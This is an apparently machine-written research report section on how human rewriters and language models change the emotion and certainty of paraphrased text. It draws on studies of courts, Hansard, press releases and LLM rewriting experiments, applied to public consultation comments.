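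Budescu and colleagues later found that readers also interpret strong probability phrases as less extreme than intended, even when nobody has rewritten them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the IPCC* (2009), 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the phrases were meant to convey. Their typical estimates were well below 90% for "very likely" and well above 10% for "very unlikely". A follow-up in 24 countries found the same tendency, and printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced it.

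A paraphrase that changes "probably" to "likely" may therefore matter less than which official reads it, but other small changes matter more. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, described a medical treatment to people either as having "some possibility" of helping or as "quite uncertain" to help. The two phrases suggested similar probabilities, but far more people recommended the treatment after reading "some possibility". In the same way, "there is some chance that a shuttle would help" encourages a council to try one, while "it is doubtful that a shuttle would help" does not, even if both mean about 30%.

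Speakers also use hedges to soften a request or a disagreement so that the listener doesn't lose face, as Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson describe in *Politeness* (1987). The listener has to work out whether a hedge expresses doubt or politeness. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from a condition soon. Participants judged a severe condition such as deafness more probable than a milder one such as insomnia, although the doctor had used the same word. Those who took "possibly" as the doctor's way of breaking bad news gently gave higher probabilities.

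The dialysis comment is ambiguous in the same way. The resident may have hedged because they weren't sure the bus would miss the clinic, or because they knew it would from years of making the journey and wanted to be kind to the person who drew the map. Deleting the hedges would misrepresent the resident in the first case but be roughly accurate in the second. Since we can't tell from the text which is true, a cautious rewriter should leave the hedges in.

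### Readers who discount emotion

Forceful wording may also harm the writer. Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026), in *Emotions on Our Screens*, ran six pre-registered experiments, meaning they published their analysis plans beforehand. In each one, Americans saw a news item, message or post about climate change, usually from an invented woman called Patricia Merrill. The table gives differences on a scale from 0 to 1 where they are useful.

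| Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 865 | A news quote with no emotion, sadness or fear | Readers judged both emotional responses less appropriate |
| 1,200 | Whether a mother cried over a school climate course, and whether she supported it | Crying lowered appropriateness by 0.095 among readers on her side and 0.060 among the others |
| 1,000 | The emotion in a quote, with readers rating the journalist | No significant difference |
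| 1,171 | The same sad message as a text, a comment, a post on X or a news quote | Few differences in sincerity or trustworthiness |
| 1,001 | A sad message with a neutral or a sad face, or as a post on X without a face | The sad face lowered sincerity by 0.11 and appropriateness by 0.075, compared with the neutral face |
| About 1,160 | A neutral message with no face, a neutral face or a sad face | The sad face lowered sincerity and appropriateness by about 0.07 each |

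In their summary, Andrews and colleagues say people find emotional posts and quotes less authentic and less appropriate than neutral ones. For written comments, only the finding about appropriateness has direct support. The drop in sincerity came from adding a sad face to the same words, and consultation comments don't include faces. Some participants explained their suspicion, and one thought that people say such things "for social media clout", which few people would expect to gain from a council's comment form.

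The effect of emotional wording was also modest. Readers in the first experiment still judged the emotional speaker's response appropriate on the whole. In the second, sharing the speaker's position changed readers' ratings by 0.28, roughly three to five times as much as her crying did. Crying didn't measurably change readers' willingness to sign a petition or attend a rally. The experiments covered sadness and fear about future climate change, so they don't show how readers would respond to anger, or to someone describing a problem they have already lived with for years.

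Even so, a resident who wants to win over strangers with a petition, or with a statement that other participants will vote on, has some reason to accept a calmer version, because readers' reactions to the speaker can distract them from the proposal. But an official who is trying to find out how much a closed bus stop matters to residents still needs the original.

### Interpreters in court

Court interpreters change the tone of testimony, even though they have less freedom than editors because the court expects everything the witness says to reach the jury. For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson recorded more than 100 hours of Spanish and English proceedings in federal, state and municipal courts in the United States. The interpreters often made testimony longer, partly by adding hedges, hesitations and polite forms of address. When a witness said "No" in Spanish, for example, the interpreter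 might say "No, sir" in English.

Berk-Seligson tested the effect of such changes by playing mock jurors recordings of the same testimony with and without them, then asking how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness seemed. The work on "sir" and "ma'am" also appears separately in Berk-Seligson (2002), *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*. The Open University's teaching material on this research reports that jurors viewed witnesses more favourably when the interpreter's English version included these words, and when it was more formal than the witness's Spanish.

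Hesitation, by contrast, tends to make a witness seem less credible. For *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (1978), Bonnie Erickson and colleagues recorded the same testimony in two styles, one direct and the other full of hedges, hesitations, polite forms and intensifiers such as "very". Listeners found the direct witness more credible. The second version combined all of these features, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but Berk-Seligson's results suggest that politeness didn't cause the difference. In Australian courts, Sandra Hale found that interpreters concentrated on the content of an answer and often added or dropped hesitations and small words such as "well". An interpreter can therefore make a confident witness sound unsure without changing the facts in the testimony.

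In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, Hale and colleagues also tested the effect of the interpreter's accent. Participants rated a witness as more credible and honest when the interpreter had a foreign accent, the opposite of what earlier research on witnesses' own accents had suggested. The direction of the effect is puzzling, but the result confirms that listeners form their view of a witness partly from the interpreter's voice.

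The closest courtroom parallel to the bus comment is a mock trial that Japanese interpreters held at a conference in September 2007. The case concerned an injury, and the victim's group used a lot of slang and foul language. Nakamura (2008), in *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges*, concluded that the interpreters' interventions, including omissions, gravely affected the impressions of the mock lay judges, the ordinary citizens who help decide a case. One staged trial can't show how often this happens. But swearing in a fight may be evidence about who was threatening whom, so an interpreter who tones it down can change the evidence as well as the speaker's image.

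### Court reporters and African American English

Court reporters are supposed to record what people say without correcting their English. In the United States, they are certified as 95% or 98% accurate, depending on the certifying organisation, but the tests don't cover non-standard dialects. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 certified reporters in Philadelphia on recordings of everyday African American English. Each reporter transcribed 83 sentences, for a total of 2,241 transcriptions.

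The reporters' accuracy was 82.9%, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). Their error rate was more than three times what the less demanding certificate allows. Errors changed the content in 31% of the transcriptions, or roughly 695. One reporter turned "He don't be in that neighborhood" into "We going to be in this neighborhood". In AAE, "be" here marks a habit, so the speaker meant that the man is not usually there. The transcript changed the person and the time, and it dropped the "don't", which changed the answer to a question a court might ask.

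The reporters also had to paraphrase what they heard in standard English, and they got only about a third of the sentences right. This task is the closest in the experiment to a rewrite step. A reporter who doesn't understand "he don't be" can still type it as heard, which leaves the words for a reader who understands them better. To paraphrase it, the reporter must guess, and a wrong guess looks as fluent as a right one.

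Some of the errors came from mishearing an accent, which could affect dictated comments but not typed ones. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) compared private transcription services that used people with services that used AI. Both made more mistakes with Black English than with standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally. Separate experiments have examined how language models rewrite written AAE.

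### Editors of parliamentary debates

Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, is probably the longest-running example of rewriting in politics. It is officially a "substantially verbatim" report, with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023), a history of its language, finds only two consistent features in its wording since 1803: it is not verbatim, and it is in formal English.

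Earlier reporting was much freer. In the eighteenth century Parliament prohibited reports of its debates, and Samuel Johnson wrote some for a magazine after visiting the gallery only once. Other people brought him the speakers' names, the side each had taken and notes of their arguments. He composed the speeches from these, supplying all the intensity, emotion and certainty himself. When guests at a dinner praised his impartiality, he said he had kept up appearances but "took care that the whig dogs should not have the best of it."

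Modern editors work under much stricter rules. Sandra Mollin's *The Hansard Hazard* (2007) compared the official report, Hansard, with her own transcript of recordings of the same sittings. The report omitted hesitations and unfinished sentences, but the editors also replaced some of the speakers' words and grammar with more formal and conservative ones. A 2015 conference paper, *Representing spoken political discourse in the digital era*, cites her research as evidence that Hansard often understates the force of exchanges. The paper concerns Prime Minister's Questions, a rowdy weekly session in which much of the force lies in threats to an opponent's standing, so a milder record leaves out much of what happened.

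How much these changes matter depends on what the record is for. Cribb and Rochford, in *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse*, compared Hansard with what happened at Prime Minister's Questions, looking at wording, performance and interruptions, and concluded that Hansard "does what it purports to do". For example, a lawyer who wants to know what a minister promised needs a record of the promise but has little use for a record of the shouting in the background.

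There is also a good argument that an exact transcript would be unfair. Alexander quotes John Campbell, a parliamentary reporter who later became Lord Chancellor and so had experience of both reporting speeches and giving them. Campbell observed that listeners hardly notice a speaker's slips and repetitions, because the voice, the eye and the gestures make up for them, but the same slips look bad in print. Some editing restores the impression that the audience had. This argument supports tidying a comment that a resident dictated over the phone. It is much weaker for typed comments, since the writer of "DONE" was already writing for readers and chose capitals in place of a raised voice.

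Editors can indicate a speech's force without reproducing the speech exactly. When applause drowned out the end of one of Sir Robert Peel's sentences in February 1843, the report included a note in brackets about it. Speakers could also correct the record, and they revised about 650 speeches in 1843. One member complained in 1877 that a colleague had spent two hours correcting a one-hour speech. From 1889 until the early twentieth century, an asterisk marked speeches that the speaker had revised.

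### When people make a claim stronger

People who rewrite research for the public often make its claims stronger, whereas rewriters in courtrooms and parliaments tend to make speech calmer. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers behind them and the news stories that followed. A third of the press releases claimed more about cause and effect than the paper did, and 40% gave more direct advice to readers.

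The first rewrite seemed to strongly affect later ones. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories overstated it too, compared with 18% when the press release did not. The study was observational, so some findings may have been tempting for everyone to exaggerate. But journalists who work from a press release can easily miss that a "may" was deleted, as can officials who work from a paraphrase.

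Summaries of climate research show a different kind of strengthening. After each IPCC assessment, the lead authors and member governments condense a technical summary for policymakers, and newspapers then report on the shorter version. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments between 1990 and 2023 and from ten major American and British news outlets. Both the policymaker summaries and the news reports moved claims towards the more severe end of their source, and left- and right-leaning outlets did so similarly.

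The claims stayed within the scientific ranges that the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasising the larger effects within a range, less from understating the uncertainty, and almost none from relying on worst-case emissions scenarios. Suppose a resident writes that the bus is usually between 5 and 40 minutes late. Summarising this as "delays of up to 40 minutes" makes the service sound worse than the resident did. The summary is accurate and has no stronger adjective or missing hedge, so a search for deleted "maybes" would not detect the change.

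In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, calls these results potentially very significant but preliminary, because the data files were not yet public when he wrote. Language models did the scoring, so any bias in how they judge severity could affect the measured shift. Emphasising the upper end of a range can also be reasonable when the reader, such as a planner, has to prepare for the worst.

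### A human standard for a model

A model that softens comments may be no worse than the staff member who would otherwise restate them. When comments need translating, the fair test is to give the same comments to both. If officials could just as well read the originals, it means very little that the model paraphrases better than a person.

These studies are most useful for deciding what to check in a paraphrase. Checking only for softening would miss a paraphrase that adds "sir", drops "may" or quotes only the longest delay. The human figures can't serve as a standard for the model, because the people studied were doing different work. Court reporters were working from sound, and university press officers were trying to attract attention. Nobody was restating consultation comments for a council, so an organiser who wants to know how well staff would do that would have to test them on it.

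It also has to test separately whether readers find the paraphrase's wording as forceful as the original's and whether they can still tell how much the issue matters to the writer. An organiser can check the second by asking writers to rate the issue's importance when they submit their comments. A paraphrase can match the original's force but fail to show how much the issue matters, as an equally calm version of the landowner's refusal would if it left out "No offer will change that".

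The number of rewriters also matters. Ten staff members have different habits, so some of their errors may cancel out over a thousand comments, whereas a single model applies the same habits to every comment. This is a conjecture, and Hansard shows that a house style can make human editors fairly uniform too. Adding people also doesn't help if they all have the same difficulty. The 27 reporters in Philadelphia worked separately, but they still produced worse transcripts for speakers of African American English.

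## Experiments on emotion when language models rewrite text

Researchers have asked language models to rephrase tweets, edit student essays and rewrite personal stories, and have measured how emotional the texts were before and after. The results seem to contradict each other. The tweets became more neutral, while the essays and stories gained emotional words.

### Short posts become more neutral

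*Echoes of Authenticity*, by Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal, appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the researchers compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with versions that several language models had rephrased, scoring both with sentiment analysis tools, which estimate how positive or negative a text sounds. Rephrasing moved strongly positive and strongly negative tweets towards neutral. It did the same to Amazon product reviews, so the effect isn't confined to political subjects.

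The researchers also varied the models and the prompts. The scores still moved towards neutral when the prompt told the model to keep the original sentiment, so one badly worded prompt is unlikely to have caused the result. They then repeated earlier research on public feeling about climate change, using rephrased tweets instead of the originals, and got noticeably different results. This part of the study most resembles a consultation because it concerns a conclusion about many people as well as the tone of each text. The researchers also propose ways to correct for the shift.

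ScienceBlog doesn't report how much the scores changed. With 50,000 tweets, a tiny change can be statistically significant, so a significant change may be too small for a reader to notice.

Some of the movement could also come from errors in the scoring. A tweet may get an extreme score partly because of an error by the sentiment tool. The tool probably won't repeat that error in full on a paraphrase, so even a perfectly faithful paraphrase will tend to score nearer the middle. This effect, called regression to the mean, applies to texts chosen for their extreme scores. It doesn't narrow the range of scores across the whole collection, because new errors push other texts' scores outwards.

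Eshghi said in comments published by the technology news site DIGIT that rephrasing reduced the variation in sentiment. This suggests that the whole collection narrowed, because regression to the mean would not reduce the variation. He added that negative texts moved towards neutral more than positive ones, so the collection became more positive overall. If the same thing happened in a consultation on a bus plan, critics' comments would lose more force than supporters' comments. A tie could then look like approval, as in the earlier example where a rewrite halved one side's scores.

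However, a sentiment score is a poor measure of which emotion a text expresses. Anger about a cancelled bus and grief about a death can get the same negative score. The score can't be used to measure stance either, since "I'd be heartbroken if the council dropped this plan" sounds negative but supports the plan. The small test of Apple's writing tools described earlier did measure anger separately, and its result for the "Professional" setting is consistent with the result for tweets.

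### Essays and stories gain emotional words

In the editing experiment described earlier, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays that predate ChatGPT. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece suitable for a local newspaper, then revised the draft using the expert's feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's edit with the student's own revision.

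Abdulhai and colleagues measured emotion with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions, such as anger, fear and joy, and to positive or negative sentiment. When asked for a general revision, the models increased the share of positive words by 37–54%, negative words by 24–38% and words linked to trust by 17–53%. The students' own revisions usually changed each category by less than 5%. The models' increases are large, but much smaller than the rough doubling that the researchers describe in their introduction.

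Those percentages shouldn't be applied to lighter edits. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked the models for minimal edits, meaning only necessary corrections, and describe the rise in emotional language as general. Their grammar figures are clearer evidence that this request did little to restrain the models. Under minimal edits, adjective use still rose by 40–87% and pronoun use fell by 31–56%.

Leaving out the expert's feedback made the emotional changes larger. That version of the experiment is closer to a consultation, where nobody gives the model separate advice on each resident's comment.

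Van Nuenen used more personal material. His 300 stories averaged 244 words and included transcribed oral histories, written recollections and Reddit posts, some from the forum OffMyChest. In March 2026, he had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every story under three prompts, which produced 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and the second asked only for a rewrite. The third asked the model to improve the story while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone. This third prompt reduced the changes but did not prevent them.

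He then measured 13 features of style. The table shows eight of them under the plain improvement prompt, averaged over the three models. The effect size, d, is the average change relative to the variation in the texts or in the changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Feature | Average change | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
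| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |

Emotional words, which van Nuenen counted with the same word list, therefore became more common, though not in every story. He calculated d for emotional words by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.58 means that about 72% of the rewrites gained emotional words and about 28% lost them. We can't tell from the average whether the most emotional stories were among those that lost them.

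Informal writing alone doesn't explain why the results for tweets differed. In van Nuenen's breakdown for GPT-5.4, emotional words increased in the Reddit posts as well as in the oral histories and the more formal recollections.

### More emotional words, less of the person

The stories became less personal even as they gained emotional words. One writer described a break-up in a long run-on sentence that included "I'm absolutely broken". GPT-5.4 kept the phrase, expanded "I'm" to "I am", and divided the rest into orderly sentences. These edits would barely change a count of emotional words. But van Nuenen points out that the breathless sentence conveyed that the writer was overwhelmed, while the rewrite sounds like someone who has had time to reflect.

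He found the same tendency across the stories. Phrases that look back on events, such as "I now realize", became more common (d = +0.49), and so did abstract nouns (d = +0.58). Words that give reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", became less common (d = −0.47). For a complaint, the loss of reasons may matter more than any change in the number of emotional words. Suppose a resident writes:

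> We're furious because they cancelled our bus and never asked us.

A model might produce:

> There is deep frustration and disappointment over the cancellation of the bus service.

The invented rewrite has two words for feelings where the original has one. But it leaves out who is frustrated, who cancelled the bus, and the resident's main grievance, that nobody asked them. It would probably still get a high semantic similarity score, a number computed from vector representations of two texts to check whether they mean much the same. Van Nuenen's rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 on such a score, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts, but texts with a high score can still differ in tone.

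The student essays became less personal too. When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that people argued more often from personal experience, while models relied more on statistics and logic. One student had joked that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the film reference and added forceful language that didn't express anything the student felt, writing of "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement".

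The models also replaced more words than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word use diverges. The students' own revisions mostly scored 0.2–0.3. Claude Haiku, whose edits changed the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's edits scored above 0.7. If a model replaces that many of a resident's words, any anger in the rewritten comment is partly expressed in the model's words.

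When many people use the same few models, their texts also become more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues cite several works on this, including Sourati and colleagues (2026). Van Nuenen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made stories more alike on 45 of 58 stylistic measures. These measures cover style in general, so they don't show that the stories became more alike in emotion. But when everyone's sentences have the same rhythm, readers will find it harder to recognise angry residents by how they write.

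### When a model writes the text itself

In an experiment separate from their test of editing, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated little or none of their essay with it, and 27 relied on it heavily. A second model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral.

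The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%. There were only 27 heavy users, so each essay makes up almost four percentage points of their figure, and a few essays could change the result considerably.

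The bigger problem is that only access to the model was randomly assigned. The heavy users chose to rely on it, and people who have no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write their essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but any effect would be harder to detect because many of the 55 barely used the model.

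The trial also measured stance, whereas the tweet study measured tone. A text can be neutral in one but not the other, for example by firmly opposing a proposal in calm language, so the two findings of greater neutrality don't confirm each other. The trial does suggest that a resident who asks a model to write a comment from scratch may submit a weaker opinion than the one they hold.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. An organiser who asks residents only whether they are happy with a paraphrase could therefore miss that it doesn't sound like them.

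Models also tend to write more calmly when they join someone else's conversation. In a paper for the 2026 ICWSM, a conference on social media research, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude either answer or continue climate change discussions from Twitter and Reddit. The models weakened negative emotions and often made them neutral or even positive. The pattern may not hold for every emotion. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, also finds lower intensity in most categories but discusses an increase in fear and anger.

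This resembles the result for rephrased tweets, but a calm reply to an angry post doesn't misrepresent the post, and may well be sensible. A rewrite stands in for what the author wrote, so a calmer one can misrepresent how the author felt. A model's preference for calm replies might help explain why its rewrites of angry posts are calmer, but experiments on replies can't show how much anger a rewrite removes.

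### Why the results disagree

Two research groups used the student essays but measured emotion differently. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models improve several collections of argumentative texts, including three drafts of each essay about self-driving cars. Their most detailed analysis used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a sentiment classifier, a program that scores a whole text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Across all the collections, the average score fell from about 0.13 before rewriting to 0.11 after.

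Huber and Niklaus interpret this as a move towards a more neutral tone. The change was very small, about 1% of the length of the scale, and the original texts contained little strong feeling. Because they were mildly positive on average, becoming more neutral would look the same as becoming more negative. Not all the texts in the study became more neutral, since the short German ones, most of which had been neutral, became much more positive.

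The changes to individual texts are also hard to summarise. The median change in score was −15%, but the mean was +629%. Huber and Niklaus divided each change by the original score, so a text that went from 0.001 to 0.05 would count as a rise of 4,900%. The median is more informative here, but changes varied widely around it, with scores falling by more than 20% in about 46% of texts and rising by more than 20% in 27%.

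How can a classifier find slightly less positive sentiment when a word list finds more positive and more negative words? Part of the answer is that a sentiment score measures the balance between the two. Suppose an essay contains 20 positive words and 10 negative ones, and an edit raises these to 28 and 13, increases of 40% and 30%. The essay now has 41 emotional words where it had 30, or 37% more. But if the balance is the difference between positive and negative words divided by their total, it changes only from

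(20 − 10) / 30 = 0.33

to

(28 − 13) / 41 = 0.37

A measure of balance would therefore barely change even if emotional vocabulary increased a lot. This doesn't explain the slight fall that Huber and Niklaus found, which may be due to their different model, prompts and sentiment tool, or to the other texts in their collections.

Word counts can also mismeasure emotion. The bus comment at the start of this report has 28 words, and its paraphrase has 14. Suppose a word list includes one negative word from each, "damn" from the original and "dissatisfied" from the paraphrase. The frequency of negative words then doubles, from 3.6 to 7.1 per hundred words, although most readers would find the original much angrier. The capitals in "DONE" would also make no difference to the count, and "annoyed" and "furious" would count equally if both were on the list.

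The loss of function words can have a similar effect on longer texts. Suppose half the words in a story are function words. In van Nuenen's rewrites, function words fell by 8.4% on average, which would cut their share of the story to 45.8% and raise the share of all other words to 54.2%. If emotional words kept the same share of those other words, they would become 8.4% more frequent without the model adding any emotion, which is more than half of the 14.4% increase he found. The same could have happened in the student essays, where models cut pronouns and words such as "the" far more sharply.

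Sentiment classifiers can also err in the other direction and rate a polite rewrite as harsher than the original. If a classifier counts "Oh great" as praise, it might score the original bus comment as mixed and "I am dissatisfied" as clearly negative. Some tools also treat capitals and exclamation marks as signs of strength, so changing "DONE" to "done" would lower the score. That drop would be roughly right, since the writer used capitals for emphasis.

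The starting texts probably affect the results as much as the measures do. A rewrite can remove much more emotion from an angry tweet than from a calm essay about self-driving cars. If models move all texts towards the same moderately emotional style, the angriest will become calmer and the calmest will become more emotional. The table shows an invented example in which a rewrite moves each comment halfway towards 7 emotional words per hundred.

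| Comment | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 4.5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6.5 |
| Angry | 10 | 8.5 |
| Average | 6 | 6.5 |

The average rises by about 8%, as it might in a study of essays, even though the angry comment has lost 15% of its emotional words. So both sets of findings could be correct. The contractions in van Nuenen's rewrites followed a similar pattern, as described earlier. But he reports results for emotional words by type of source, which doesn't separate stories that began calm from those that began with strong feeling. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

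The wording of the request seems to matter less. Van Nuenen's two prompts, one asking the model to rewrite a story and the other to improve it, moved the features in the same directions, with average effect sizes of 1.16 and 1.11 respectively. The tweet study also found its shift under several prompts. However, a prompt that explicitly asks for politeness, or for less emotion, could still have a much larger effect.

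The choice of model affects the size of the changes. Under the improvement prompt, van Nuenen's average effect size was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all three changed the use of emotional words in the same direction, so differences between models are a weaker explanation for why tweets and stories changed in opposite directions. The opposite results most likely come from a combination of different starting texts and different measures. To separate these two causes, researchers would need to have the same models rewrite both angry posts and calm essays, and apply both measures to each.

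### What this means for angry comments

A consultation comment is usually more like a tweet than a student essay. It is often short, and someone who has waited ten years for a bus service is more likely to be angry than a student asked to discuss self-driving cars. The tweet study is therefore probably the better guide, and organisers should expect rewriting to make many angry comments milder, even if the prompt asks the model to preserve their sentiment. The size of this effect is uncertain. One important difference is that the people who wrote the tweets were addressing the public and had no particular reason to expect a reply from an authority.

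The studies of essays and stories suggest that a rewrite can remove a comment's anger without reducing the number of emotional words, so an organiser who only counts those words could miss the change. For example, a model can replace "I'm sick of your excuses" with "residents have expressed profound sadness and concern", which has more emotional words but expresses a different emotion. An official might respond to the sadness with sympathy and not realise that the resident was accusing the council of making excuses.

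None of the measures in these experiments records whom a writer is angry with, or why. This is a serious gap for consultations, because a council needs to know whether residents blame the bus company, the roadworks or the council itself. A rewrite could change anger at a broken promise into general frustration with public transport while keeping the comment just as negative.

The experiments also don't show what human readers would notice. Software did the scoring, and van Nuenen says it remains unclear which of his measured changes readers can perceive. Huber and Niklaus asked two people with computer science backgrounds to compare original and improved arguments without knowing which was which, and the two preferred the improved version 79% of the time. But a reader can prefer the polite version of an angry comment and still misjudge how angry its writer was.

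A typical rewrite step asks for polite standard English, but neither Van Nuenen nor Abdulhai and colleagues asked their models for that. Asking for politeness should remove more anger than simply asking for a rewrite, so their results may underestimate how much anger a comment loses in a consultation. They might also overestimate the loss when an organiser asks a model only to correct spelling in a two-sentence comment, because such a short text gives the model less to change.

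It is also unclear how often the loss would change a decision. The repeated climate research shows that rephrasing can alter a conclusion drawn from thousands of texts, but those conclusions came from sentiment scores. An official who reads the comments might infer the residents' anger from a fact that survived the rewrite, such as the ten years of waiting. To test this, researchers would need to give some officials the original comments and others the paraphrases, then compare what they decide about the bus.

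## Experiments on tentativeness and certainty

The paraphrase of the bus comment turned "Maybe a shuttle would help, I don't know" into "A shuttle would help." A measure of anger or sadness would not detect this change, because the resident expressed neither about the shuttle. Belem and colleagues looked for this kind of change by having language models reword about 1,200 sentences from science and medicine, then checking whether each new version sounded as sure as the original.

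### How often rewriting changes certainty

They call such a change certainty distortion. If c is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, meaning the rewrite sounds surer than the original (an upward shift) or less sure (a downward shift). If 30% of rewrites shift upward and 20% shift downward, the distortion is 50%. Because c can't be measured directly, another language model compared the two versions and judged which sounded surer. It agreed with the human consensus at least as well as a typical person did.

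The experiments used 397 one-sentence research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen for tentative wording such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the research findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed, then how many became more certain for each one that became less certain.

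| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Up per down, science | Up per down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
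| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These rates include slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only the shifts that the judge labeled clear, the range for news rewriting fell from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%.

Some of the changes are easy to recognise, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced "appears to be" with "is" in a sentence about what influences doctors' use of antibiotics. In another rewrite, the three in four participants who "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an advertising code became participants who "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which presents their opinion as a discovery. A consultation summary could do the same to an accusation by saying that residents had "identified" favouritism in a planning decision.

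The same judge found that certainty had also shifted in 23.9% of the published news sentences about these findings. The comparison is rough, because the journalists may have known more about the research than the models could learn from the one sentence they were given. But it suggests that the models were doing more than reproducing the average science reporter's habits.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap between the scientific and medical results. For scientific paraphrases, models had instructions to avoid copying phrases from the original, which makes it harder to keep words like "may". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule. The plain-language prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models distorted certainty least on that task.

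### Tentative sentences firm up more often than firm ones soften

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Part of this imbalance could be unavoidable, because there is little room to make a heavily hedged sentence more tentative or a definite one more certain. If most of the original sentences were tentative, these floor and ceiling effects would produce mostly increases in certainty.

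To check, Belem and colleagues ranked the sentences by certainty and compared the most tentative quarter with the firmest quarter. Because the groups were the same size, the limits alone should have made about as many tentative sentences more certain as firm sentences less certain. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50–75% of the tentative sentences more certain but only 20–50% of the firm ones less certain. In medicine, the figures were generally 25–30% and under 16%.

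This is a good argument, but equal group sizes don't fully settle the question, because tentative sentences may lie further from the middle than firm ones. In the examples that Belem and colleagues print from their ranking of X-ray sentences, the firmest has a certainty score about seven times that of a middling one, while the middling one's score is about 7,000 times that of the most tentative. A model that pulled every sentence towards the middle would therefore change the tentative ones more, and those changes would be easier for the judge to detect. But such a model would not make firm sentences even firmer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this to about 20% of the firmest scientific findings. For example, Gemini changed one research team's "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

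Hedges are also easy to cut, and shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain. But shortening can't be the whole explanation either, because several models still raised certainty in about 45–55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

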